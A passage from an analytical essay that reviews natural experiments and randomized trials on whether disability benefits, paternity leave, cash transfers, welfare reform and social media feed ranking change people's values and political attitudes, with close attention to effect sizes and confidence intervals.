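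These results count against a steady decline in the work ethic after 1981, when Lindbeck and Nyberg's account would predict one. They provide little evidence about earlier decades, when benefits grew most. Also, the question is about raising children, and people may think honesty and tolerance matter more for a child without valuing work any less.

A more direct survey question is whether it is ever justifiable to claim benefits one isn't entitled to. In a 2008 study that Corneo cites, Friedrich Heinemann found more acceptance of this where benefits had risen over the previous twenty years. He also found more acceptance among younger generations, but later researchers disputed that result. The survey evidence is mixed, and none of it comes from comparing people who received different benefits by chance.

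### Norwegian parents and their appeal judges

Children of people on benefits are more likely to claim benefits themselves, but families also share illnesses, neighbourhoods and poor schools. In *Family Welfare Cultures*, Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad (2014) separated the effect of a parent's benefits from these shared circumstances by comparing families in which the parent's disability appeal went by chance to a lenient or a strict judge.

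Norwegian officials approve about three-quarters of disability claims at the first stage. About a quarter of the rejected applicants appeal to a court in Oslo, where a department head assigns cases to judges in rotation without knowing their contents. The judge reads the file and never meets the applicant. Judges at the 90th percentile of leniency allowed about 22% of appeals, while those at the 10th percentile allowed about 9%. The main analysis covered 14,722 children who were already adults when the judge decided their parent's case.

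When a parent received the benefit because the judge was lenient, the child's chance of claiming disability benefits within five years rose by 6 percentage points (margin of error about 2 to 10). After ten years the increase was 12 points. Only about 3% of these children would have claimed if the judge had turned the parent down. The award also lowered the children's chance of having a job five years later by 14 points, although that estimate is imprecise.

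These figures apply to borderline cases, where the outcome depended on which judge heard the case. About a quarter of the families were in this group, and most of the others would have lost whichever judge they had. A child whose parent is plainly too ill to work may learn little from an award that everyone expected.

Dahl and colleagues also studied people living at the four nearest addresses on each side of the appellants. A neighbour's award lowered their own chance of claiming by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a decrease of about 2.7 points to an increase of about 2.1. An effect as large as the one on children is therefore very unlikely. The estimates for siblings and spouses were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

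The result for neighbours does not support the idea that shame falls as more people nearby claim, but it is a weak test. In the numerical example, one more claimant in a street of 20 households would reduce the shame of claiming by only €50 a month. Neighbours also may not know that somebody has won an appeal. The norm could still weaken across a whole country without a visible effect between neighbours.

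### What the Norwegian children may have learned

The children of parents who won their appeals had no advantage in knowing how to fill in the forms, since all the parents had applied and appealed. Most of the children were too old for the award to have changed how their parents brought them up. This leaves Dahl and colleagues with two main explanations. The children may have come to believe that applying was likely to succeed, or to feel less ashamed of claiming.

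The disorders that children reported suggest that beliefs were involved. Among the additional children who applied because their parent had a lenient judge, 63% reported the same broad type of disorder as the parent, compared with about 31% of all children who applied. The additional applicants seem to have concluded that officials accept claims for that type of disorder. If so, they were mistaken, because their parents had won because they happened to get a lenient judge. But a child who has watched a parent live on benefits because of back pain might also come to see back pain as a respectable reason not to work, which would be a change in attitude rather than belief.

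If children had lost their shame about benefits in general, we would expect them to have also claimed more ordinary social assistance, which carries a strong stigma in Norway. The estimated effect on these claims was 0.1 percentage points. But the margin of error runs from about −11 to +11 points, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on disability claims. It can't show whether the children's attitudes to other benefits changed.

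### Dutch parents just under and over 45

In the Netherlands, about 12% of the eligible population was receiving disability benefits by the late 1980s. A 1993 reform made doctors rely on more objective diagnoses and widened the range of jobs that counted as suitable for a claimant. Officials re-examined existing claimants who were under 45 on 1 August 1993, while older claimants stayed under the old rules. In *Intergenerational Spillovers in Disability Insurance*, Dahl and Gielen (2020) compared the children of claimants who were just under the age cutoff with the children of those who were just over it.

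The reform reduced the younger parents' benefits by an average of €1,300 a year, or 13%, and an extra 5.4% of them left the programme. By 2014 their children were 37 years old on average. About 10% of all the children had claimed disability benefits at some point. Having a parent under the stricter rules lowered that share by 1.1 percentage points, or 11%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way.

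Some of the parents who didn't leave stayed on a smaller benefit, which could have affected their children too, so dividing the 1.1 points by the 5.4% of parents who left doesn't show that each departure reduced a child's chance of claiming by 20 points. The Dutch estimate therefore describes the whole reform, while the Norwegian one describes a parent's successful appeal, and their sizes aren't comparable. The estimates are consistent in direction, though, since giving a parent benefits makes children more likely to claim and restricting a parent's benefits makes them less likely to.

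The Dutch children's lives also changed in other ways. Those with a parent under the stricter rules

- earned about 2% more in total by 2014,
- completed 0.12 more years of education,
- were 15% less likely to be arrested for a serious crime, and
- were 11% less likely to receive drugs for a mental health condition as adults, if they had been 14 or younger when the re-examinations began.

Most of these effects were absent among children who had already left home. Among children whose parents had not been on disability benefits, there was also no difference between those with a parent just under 45 and those with a parent just over 45, so the effects are unlikely to come from some unrelated advantage of having a slightly younger parent.

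More money at home cannot explain the improvement. The affected parents replaced much of their lost benefit with earnings, but their total income changed little at first and later fell. They also had less time to supervise their children. Dahl and Gielen propose three other explanations. The children may have learned about employment from a working parent and seen that parent as a role model. Home may have become less stressful once the parent had a job. Finally, the children may have concluded that they could not rely on the government, and so prepared to support themselves.

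Only the role-model explanation clearly involves a change in values, and even a role model may mainly teach a child how to find and keep a job. Concluding that the government is unreliable is a change in belief. A calmer home could improve a child's health and schooling, and healthier, better educated adults need disability benefits less, however they feel about claiming them.

The children's use of other benefits provides a better test than it did in Norway. If they had become more ashamed of living on public money, they should also have received less unemployment benefit and social assistance. Their disability income fell by 16%, but their total income from other benefits barely changed, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 5%. This suggests that the change was specific to disability insurance, but some people who avoided disability benefits may have needed another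 benefit instead, which would hide a general decline in claiming.

### Effects on grandchildren

*Persistent Effects of Social Program Participation on the Third Generation*, a later study by Dahl and Gielen (2025), makes family circumstances a more plausible explanation. It found that grandchildren of people under the stricter rules were 18% less likely to be born prematurely and 18% less likely to have a low birth weight. These grandchildren later repeated a school year 13% less often, and their health care cost 8% less.

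Newborns have no views about work, so the reform must have affected these babies through something in their parents' lives, such as better health, more education or a higher income. Those advantages could also explain why the parents claimed less. A stronger work ethic might have first led the parents to study and earn more, but the birth records cannot show whether it did.

These findings don't show that disability benefits generally harm families. The Dutch system had been unusually easy to enter, and most of the parents who lost benefits could work. Taking benefits from parents who are too ill to replace the income by working could hurt their children.

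### A thousand dollars a month

The studies of disability benefits infer values from behaviour, but an American trial asked people about their values directly. OpenResearch, a research organization, randomly chose 1,000 low-income adults to receive an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years, and paid another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that the larger payments led people to work slightly less, yet raised an index of the value they placed on work by 2%. The index averaged answers to World Values Survey questions about the importance of work. People who received the larger payments were also more likely to favour work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

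OpenResearch gives no standard error or confidence interval for the 2%, but the group sizes give a rough idea of its precision. With 1,000 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, a difference must be at least about 0.08 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If, for example, the index runs from 1 to 5 and the comparison group averages 4, a 2% rise is 0.08 points. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.14 points and the rise is significant. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.17 and the rise could be due to chance. Either way, a substantial fall in the value of work is unlikely, so the trial is better evidence that the cash did not weaken the work ethic than that it strengthened it.

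Recipients may also have wanted to appear deserving. In interviews, many contrasted themselves with people who would waste the money. Kenzie, a mother of four from Illinois, was customizing shoes and painting murals when the payments began. She used some of the money to train for an insurance licence and had a formal job by the end. She credited her own effort as well as the cash, and said her former husband would have done nothing good with it. OpenResearch thinks such success confirmed people's belief in hard work. That may be true of those who found jobs, but it is less likely to explain the average result, because recipients as a group worked less. Some may have praised work to justify receiving so much money.

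The trial still shows why it is risky to infer values from hours worked. The cash let people turn down a bad job, study or spend more time with their children, and they could do any of these things while valuing work as much as before.

The trial tested only part of the original hypothesis. Disability benefits depend on being unable to work, but recipients in the trial could keep the money if they took a job, so they didn't have to break a work norm to receive it. The payments also reached too few people to change what a whole town considered normal, and they ended after three years, too soon to show how recipients' children would think about work.

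### Mothers who moved into work

The hypothesis can also be tested in reverse, by asking whether policies that push people into jobs change their views. The Earned Income Tax Credit gives money to low-income Americans who work, and most of it goes to parents. Congress has expanded the credit several times since the 1970s, and in the 1990s Congress also made cash welfare harder to receive without working. Bastian (2026), in *Does Employment Shift Mothers' Voting Behavior and Political Identity?*, uses both changes to estimate how employment affected lower-income mothers' politics.

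Mothers who went to work because of these policies became more conservative and more likely to support conservative policies. They also became less likely to vote, less involved in civic life and less knowledgeable about politics. The effects were largest for unmarried, younger and less educated mothers, and much stronger outside metropolitan areas.

Bastian proposes that co-workers were part of the cause. Employment rose more among non-White women, but the political shift was concentrated among White women, who were entering workplaces with more conservative colleagues. This resembles the case of Festinger's foreman, who was expected to adopt the opinions of the people around him in his new role. Women whose own mothers had not worked also changed more, perhaps because having a job was a bigger break from their upbringing.

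The result depends on the assumption that the policies affected political views only by moving mothers into work. The tax credit also raised family incomes, and the welfare reform came with a public campaign against dependence on the state, so either might have influenced opinions directly. A working mother also pays taxes and has more reason to object to them, even if her views on fairness stay the same. Still, Bastian measures political attitudes as well as behaviour, and the results suggest that a policy designed to raise employment also changed those attitudes.

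### What a direct test would need

Parents' receipt of disability benefits has clearly affected whether their children later claim them, at least in families where the parent's eligibility was in doubt. The Dutch reform also changed children's education, earnings and health. A change in how people value work may have caused these effects, but that is inferred from their behaviour, and changed expectations or family circumstances would also explain much of it. The one trial that measured how much people valued work before and after generous payments found no sign of a decline.

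The Norwegian judges could provide a direct test if researchers asked the appellants' adult children how they felt about claiming, but the survey would have to be large. Lenient and strict judges differ by only 13 percentage points in how many appeals they allow. If a parent's award changed a child's attitude by 0.3 standard deviations, the average attitudes of the two groups of children would differ by 0.13 × 0.3, or about 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 10,000 children in each group, and the original study had fewer than 15,000 in total. The survey would also have to ask the children what they thought their chances of getting the benefit were, because someone who expects a rejection may say that she would never want to claim.

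## Fathers' leave, gender roles and the wish for children

Many supporters of leave reserved for fathers want it to change how people see mothers and fathers, as well as who looks after the baby. That makes it a less clear-cut case of unintended change than disability benefits, which governments don't pay in order to change what families think of work. But the leave can also affect values that nobody meant to change. In Spain, parents who became eligible for it waited longer before having another child, and men may have come to want fewer children.

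### Thirteen extra days in Spain

Until 2007, fathers in Spain had two days of paid leave of their own. Parents could share another ten weeks, but almost no fathers took any of it. Women spent 4.2 hours a day on housework and childcare, while men spent 1.3. A gender equality law then gave fathers 13 more days at full pay if their child was born on or after 24 March 2007. Parliament passed the law just two days earlier, so parents could not plan a pregnancy around it. About 55% of new fathers took the leave in 2008.

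Farré and González (2018), in *Does Paternity Leave Reduce Fertility?*, used birth certificates to compare parents on either side of the cut-off. Both groups would be entitled to the leave with their next child, so the leave rules gave them the same reasons to have one. They differed in whether the father had been entitled to the leave with the earlier child.

Among mothers who had another child by the end of 2013, those in eligible couples waited 16 to 38 days longer, and the average wait was almost three and a half years. Allowing for ordinary seasonal differences roughly halved the estimated delay. Eligible couples were also less likely to have another child within a given period. The ranges below cover the different ways Farré and González made the comparison.

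| | Average share having another child | Reduction among eligible couples (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All mothers, within two years | 7% | 0.5–1.0 |
| All mothers, within six years | 34% | 0.2–1.8 |
| Mothers over 30, within two years | 5% | 0.6–1.2 |
| Mothers over 30, within six years | 25% | 0.5–2.2 |

These are intention-to-treat effects. Only about half of eligible fathers took the leave, so the effect on the families of those who did could be twice as large. The delay doesn't seem to have reduced later births among younger mothers, but some older mothers may have waited until it was too late to have another child.

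The evidence for a delay is fairly good, but the evidence for fewer births is weaker. For mothers over 30, the reduction is statistically significant only when the comparison includes children born more than about 60 days from the cut-off. Earlier studies in Norway and the United States found no effect of fathers' leave on births. Farré and González suggest that Spain differed because fathers there had taken almost no leave before. They also point out that their method misses couples who decided to have a child because the father would get time off, so the leave could have had no effect on births nationally, or even increased them.

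### How many children men said they wanted

To measure how many children people want, Farré and González used the Eurobarometer, a survey that asked people in 2001, 2006 and 2011 for their personal ideal number. In 2006 Spanish men wanted more children than Spanish women did. By 2011 men wanted fewer than before and women wanted more, so that women now wanted more children than men. Men's ideal number had fallen by about 0.2 children relative to women's.

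This evidence, from 871 people aged 23 to 40, is much weaker than the birth records. In the simplest analysis, the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.42 to a rise of 0.02. Part of the change comes from women wanting more children. The survey compares all men with all women, whether or not they had become parents since the reform. Spain also entered a severe recession between the last two rounds, and if men worried more than women about losing their jobs, the number of children they wanted could have fallen even without the leave.

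The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. Suppose that a quarter of the men interviewed in 2011 had taken the new leave. If the leave explained the whole fall of 0.2 and affected only the men who took it, they would have had to want 0.8 fewer children on average. Two weeks at home is unlikely to have had such a large effect.

### Three reasons to wait

Farré and González propose three explanations for the delay. To see how they differ, suppose that a couple has another child if

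a > w + k

Here a is how much they would value another child, compared with giving more time and money to the children they have. w is the pay and career prospects the mother would give up, and k is the other burdens they expect from the child, including work and lost sleep.

The first explanation is that w rose. Mothers in eligible couples were 2.5 to 4 percentage points more likely to have a job six months after the birth, from an average of about 55%. With more to lose by stopping work again, they may have postponed the next child. This is a change in the couple's circumstances, possibly without any change in their preferences. It explains a delay in the first two years better than a lasting reduction, because in the comparison that allows for seasonal differences, the effect on mothers' employment was no longer significant after a year and had disappeared after two.

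In the second explanation, fathers' beliefs changed, because those who spent more time with a baby learned how much work it was and raised their estimate of k. Farré and González cite research in developing countries in which men who received information about the costs of having children wanted fewer.

Only the third explanation involves a change of preference. Fathers who got to know one child well may have come to prefer doing more for that child to having another, which lowers *a*. Economists describe this as a shift from the quantity of children to their "quality", meaning how much parents invest in each one. Stigler and Becker could object that practice had only made a father better at enjoying the child he had.

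The second and third explanations both depend on fathers having become more involved, and the evidence for that is imprecise. In a survey about three years after the reform, eligible fathers reported about 46 more minutes of childcare a day than other fathers. But the sample had only 290 fathers, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 minutes less to 100 minutes more. The data also can't show whether fathers learned more about what raising a child takes or changed their preferences. Researchers could ask fathers how much work and money they think a second child would take, then check whether eligible fathers still want fewer children than ineligible fathers who give the same estimate.

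Farré and González also checked whether the leave had caused couples to separate, as a reform in Sweden seems to have done. They found no sign of it in Spain.

### The children at twelve, and later

The cut-off also let researchers study the babies themselves when they were older. Farré, Felfe and colleagues (2023), in *Changing Gender Norms across Generations*, surveyed about 2,300 pupils in 16 Catalan schools, most of them aged 11 to 13. They compared pupils born in the 12 weeks after the cut-off with pupils in the same school year born in the 12 weeks before it. They then subtracted the corresponding difference among pupils born in 2006, in case children born later in the year generally give different answers.

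The pupils rated statements about the roles of men and women. They also played a game in which they guessed what their classmates would consider appropriate for the mother or father of a young child, and could earn points towards vouchers for a stationery shop. Compared with the others, pupils whose fathers had been eligible for the leave

- held more egalitarian attitudes, by 0.26 s.d.,
- were 18 percentage points more likely to say that others considered it appropriate for a mother of young children to work,
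- were 16 points more likely to say the same of a father working less than full time to look after a child,
- were 14 points more likely to do chores more typical of the other sex, such as small repairs for girls and cleaning for boys, and
- were 16 points more likely to expect a future that broke with tradition, such as working full time as a mother.

The game measures beliefs about other people, not the pupils' own preferences. Pupils on both sides of the cut-off were guessing about the same classmates, so the 18-point difference can't mean that they lived under different norms. Some pupils probably assumed that other families were like their own.

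The effects are surprisingly large for 13 days of leave that only about half of fathers took. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the comparison uses about 1,000 pupils in four groups of 250. At that size, and before any adjustment for background, an effect must reach about 0.25 s.d. to be statistically significant. The estimate of 0.26 is just above that, so the true effect could well be smaller.

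The effects also seem to fade. In the latest version of *Changing Gender Norms across Generations*, Farré, Felfe and colleagues (2026) again find more egalitarian attitudes in early adolescence, but the effects "largely disappear in late adolescence". Bowles and Polanía-Reyes count only lasting changes as endogenous preferences, so by their standard the leave doesn't seem to have changed this generation's preferences. The pupils with eligible fathers may not have become more traditional again, though, since the gap would also close if the other pupils became equally egalitarian. The 2023 version mentions a similar case from the Norwegian army, where eight weeks of living and working with female recruits made young men's attitudes more egalitarian, but the effect didn't last.

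Other recent research suggests that some effects could last into adulthood. In *Can Public Policies Break the Gender Mold?*, Fontenay and González (2026) gave 3,000 people in five countries an Implicit Association Test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely people link, for example, men with careers. Men born after their country introduced paternity leave showed less stereotyped associations than men born just before, and were more inclined to choose jobs that few men do. However, the associations this test measures can differ from the values people state. *When fathers step in* (Fontenay and González Luna, 2025), a separate study that followed children into early adulthood, found no effect of paternity leave on education, employment or family formation.

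### Knowing about the leave and living with it

Longer leave for fathers might change people's views because they hear about the policy, or because the leave changes what they do at home. Tavits, Schleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Fathers' Leave Reduces Sexist Attitudes*, tried to separate these two effects in Estonia, which raised fathers' leave from 10 to 30 days for children born from July 2020. They surveyed 1,362 people who had a baby that year or were expecting one. Fathers covered by the reform planned to take about 27 days off, and the others about 16.

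The main estimates are based on the roughly 730 parents with complete answers whose babies were due between April and September. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean more support for equality or for the measures.

| Opinions about | All parents | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women at work and in the family | +0.21 | +0.26 | +0.18 |
| Women in politics | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.17 |
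| Measures to put more women in leading political posts | +0.08 | +0.26 | −0.05 |

The first effect is statistically significant and the second is borderline. Only mothers' support rose on the third scale, which included a proposal to reserve places for women on party lists even if that excluded some men. Tavits and colleagues suggest that fathers saw such measures as disadvantaging men.

The two groups of parents answered in different halves of 2020, so the pandemic could have affected them differently. Comparisons around two false dates, 1 April and 1 October, showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the pandemic did so. The estimates depend on which births are included. In the study's supplementary material (2023), the effect on opinions about work and family is only 0.13 standard deviations when parents from the whole year are included.

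To test the effect of information alone, Tavits and colleagues surveyed 1,181 members of the public before the reform. Half read that fathers would soon get 30 days of leave, and half read only that they currently got 10. The first group expected fathers to take more leave than the second group did, but the two groups' opinions about women were practically the same.

Tavits and colleagues attribute the contrast to people's roles. In their view, people think of women as caring and men as suited to leadership partly because they usually see women and men in those roles. A father can use his leave only by taking on the caring role, so the offer makes both parents think of themselves differently. Reading about a rule does not have that effect on someone whose life stays the same. Festinger expected much the same of his newly promoted foreman.

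They also found that parents who were still expecting their baby changed their opinions about as much as those who already had one, which complicates this explanation because the expectant fathers had not yet looked after the baby. Planning to take on the role may be enough to change opinions, or having a personal stake in the policy may matter more than the role does. But the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference between the two groups. The information test is also limited because its participants were 49 years old on average and read only a short message.

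### A larger test in Denmark

Denmark increased the leave reserved for fathers from 2 to 11 weeks for children born after 1 August 2022. *Expanding Paternity Leave* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 40,000 parents when their child was 4 months old and a similar number at 18 months. Most families take the mother's leave first, so the 4-month survey came before most fathers had begun their longer leave.

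Opinions had changed little at four months. At 18 months, parents under the new rules were less inclined to agree that a pre-school child suffers if the mother works full time. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), mothers' average answer was 0.03 below a baseline of about 0.5. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, that difference would be 0.1 standard deviations, or about half the Estonian estimate. Across all the questions about gender roles and childcare, the shift was about 2.5 times as large among first-time parents as among other parents.

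Families in which the father took more than 12 weeks of leave did not change their views. Most of these fathers would have taken a long leave anyway, so the reform did not require their families to do anything differently. This supports the idea that experience matters more than information, although these families may also have had less room to become more egalitarian.

These answers could change without a change in values. Whether a child suffers when the mother works is largely a question of fact, and parents who have watched a father cope well may answer it differently while caring about equality as much as before. Danish mothers also came to consider breastfeeding less important at 9 to 12 months, which is when most fathers take their leave. They may have seen that the baby did well without it, or adjusted their opinion to fit what the new rules made them do. The Estonian answers about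 women in politics are better evidence of a broader change in attitudes, because parents don't learn how well women govern by looking after a baby.

### What the reforms were meant to change

More equal attitudes were partly an intended effect. Spain's law aimed at equality between men and women, and a central argument for Denmark's reform was that it would make fathers' leave more acceptable at work and in society. Danish parents under the new rules were more likely to think that it did.

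The Danish weeks reserved for fathers came out of leave that either parent could previously take, and parents also became less satisfied with how they had divided their leave. The share who were satisfied fell from about 90% to 50% among mothers and 60% among fathers. Most of the dissatisfied parents wanted more leave for the mother. The policy made these parents less happy without changing what they valued, since they were getting less of something they already wanted.

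The Spanish law was meant to help mothers keep their jobs and to involve fathers in childcare, not to reduce births. More generous leave might even be expected to raise births, because it helps parents combine work and family. Farré and González describe men's lower wish for children as a possible "side effect". That side effect would be hard to remove while keeping the intended ones, because mothers keeping their jobs and fathers doing more childcare may be what made another child seem a bigger sacrifice.

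Spain extended fathers' leave to 16 weeks in 2021, and fathers came to take nearly all of it, according to *Paternity leave reforms in Spain and their influence on fathers take up*. By 2023 they took an average of four of those weeks after the mother's leave had ended, whereas before 2019 they took none of their leave separately from her. If caring for children reduces men's wish for children, the longer leave should reduce it more than the original 13 days did.

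But extending leave does not always increase its intended effects. De Quinto (2025) found that the extensions of 2019 and 2020 narrowed the employment gap between men and women, but that women's employment fell relative to men's after the last extension. In *Balancing Care?*, González Motos and Marinova (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed on whether longer leave keeps fathers more involved in childcare afterwards. If their involvement doesn't last, longer leave may do little to change how many children fathers want, and any effect on later births would have to come mainly from mothers' jobs.

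## Social media feeds and political attitudes

Social media companies rank posts to keep people using their services, so any effect of the ranking on users' politics is usually unintended. Researchers have tested for such effects by randomly assigning thousands of people to different feeds on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X. The early experiments found that changing the feed did not change political attitudes. A later experiment on X suggests that this was partly because nearly all the participants had already been using a ranked feed.

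### How a ranked feed differs from a chronological one

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In a ranked or "algorithmic" feed, a recommender system adds posts from accounts she doesn't follow, moves some posts up and hides others, largely based on how likely she seems to react. For example, if she follows her local newspaper, the chronological feed shows her this morning's report on the council meeting. The ranked feed may leave it out and show her a stranger's angry post that thousands of people have shared.

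X's default feed, "For you", is ranked, and its "Following" feed is chronological. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred American users would see in each feed. The categories below overlap.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
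| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

Liberal posts were more common in both feeds, probably because Democrats outnumbered Republicans among participants by more than two to one. But the ranking boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones, and it cut news by more than half.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

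During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments. The best known, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave some users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. The users' political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the parties did not change detectably.

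Other changes to the feed had equally little effect on attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes in an experiment with 23,377 users. Removing reshared posts also left polarization unchanged.

Three months may have been too short, and Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the research, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that two years might have produced a different result. Participants' friends also stayed on the ranked feed, which could still influence what those friends posted and shared. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed. The chronological feed experiment only took the ranking away from people who were used to it, so it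 couldn't show what happens when people start using a ranked feed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could test both changes because X let its users choose between the two feeds. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, so some users of each feed kept their old setting and others switched.

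| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Switched to ranked (580) | Stayed ranked (1,918) | Switched to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Put Republican issues first | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Find the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Express anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

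Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also made them more likely to reject the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

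Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved 0.02 s.d. in the conservative direction, which is well within chance, whereas it should have moved in the liberal direction if opinions had reverted. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14 s.d., with a margin of error of roughly ±0.10 implied by the published figures, so chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

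Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap in warmth towards the two parties. The combined estimates for these outcomes were within 0.01 standard deviations of zero. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### The effect on people who used their assigned feed

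These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include participants who ignored their assignment. In the final survey, 85.4% of participants reported that they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Suppose this rate was the same in every group and everyone else used the other feed. Then 85.4% of the people assigned to the ranked feed used it, but so did 14.6% of those assigned to the chronological feed. The two groups' use of the ranked feed therefore differed by

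85.4 − 14.6 = 70.8 percentage points

and the effect on the priorities of people who complied would be

4.7 / 0.708 ≈ 6.6 percentage points

The correction widens the margin of error in the same proportion, giving a range of about 1 to 12 points, so the larger figure is no more certain than the smaller one. The correction also relies on people's own reports of which feed they used. Among those the researchers could check through a browser extension, 89% were using their assigned feed. Correcting with that rate would give an estimate of about 6.0 points.

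Switching the algorithm off had little effect, and poor compliance cannot explain why. Based on the published figures, a liberal shift of more than about 0.04 standard deviations is unlikely even after the same correction for compliance.

### Accounts that users keep following

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because the ranked feed changes whom people follow. A user sees a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of, likes it and follows the account. If she then switches to the chronological feed, she still sees that activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from every account she follows.

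The researchers examined the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who shared their X usernames. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was largest for conservative activists, and the number of liberal accounts people followed did not change significantly. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological feed made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts people followed.

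These choices also changed what the chronological feed would show. For people who had stayed on it, about 15 in every 100 posts came from conservative accounts. For people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed, about 24 did, an increase of 9. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15.

A ranked feed could have changed people's opinions even if switching it off has no effect, because users keep following the accounts they found through it. When researchers take the feed away from half of its regular users, both halves still follow those accounts. The experiment compares these two halves with each other, not with people who never used the ranked feed, so finding no difference between them would not show that the feed never influenced their opinions.

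The results fit this account. On all three political questions, three of the four groups gave similar answers, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed was the least conservative. But people were not randomly assigned their starting feeds. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen to change the default, and they were slightly older, more often white and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still have influenced both which feed people chose and how they reacted to a new one.

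No participant in the experiment switched to the ranked feed and then back to the chronological one, so the study did not directly observe whether changes in opinion last after people leave the ranked feed. A better test would move users of the chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks, return them to their old feed, and survey them several months later. It would also ask some of them to unfollow the accounts they had found while using the ranked feed. If following those accounts sustains the changes in opinion, the people who unfollowed them should move back further toward their original opinions than the other participants.

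Outside researchers rarely get that much control over a large platform. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points to services such as Bluesky, which let outsiders build and test their own feeds. But results from Bluesky might not apply to X, because the two attract different users and content.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The ranked feed as a whole had no detectable effect on affective polarization, but one kind of post within it may affect it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder X posts during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation.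 The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more for others. A week later, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

| | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth towards the other party | Margin of error |
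|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Removing hostile posts and adding them had effects of about the same size, although removing them changed exposure about four times as much. If the effect were proportional to exposure, adding posts should have cooled feelings by only about half a degree. That is within the margin of error, so the experiment does not show that adding hostile posts has a stronger effect than removing them for the same change in exposure.

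People felt less angry and sad while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, but their emotions did not differ significantly in a survey taken a day after the experiment ended. Their warmth towards the other party still differed in that survey, but a survey so soon afterwards gives little evidence of how long the difference lasted.

Of the 1,662 people who joined, 1,256 finished, and Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that the changes to the feed caused people to leave. The participants were all Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. The 5% minimum excluded about a quarter of those screened, and the same changes would probably have affected them less. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports no detectable difference between the parties.

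### Five alternative rankings over six months

A larger experiment tested whether such an effect can last when the new ranking stays in place. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared 9,386 people, who either kept the platforms' own rankings or received one of five alternatives. These

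- moved up constructive posts, such as those showing compassion or curiosity,
- did the same and also moved down insults and outrage,
- replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans,
- replaced political posts with ones that supporters of both parties would probably find valuable, or
- added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings.

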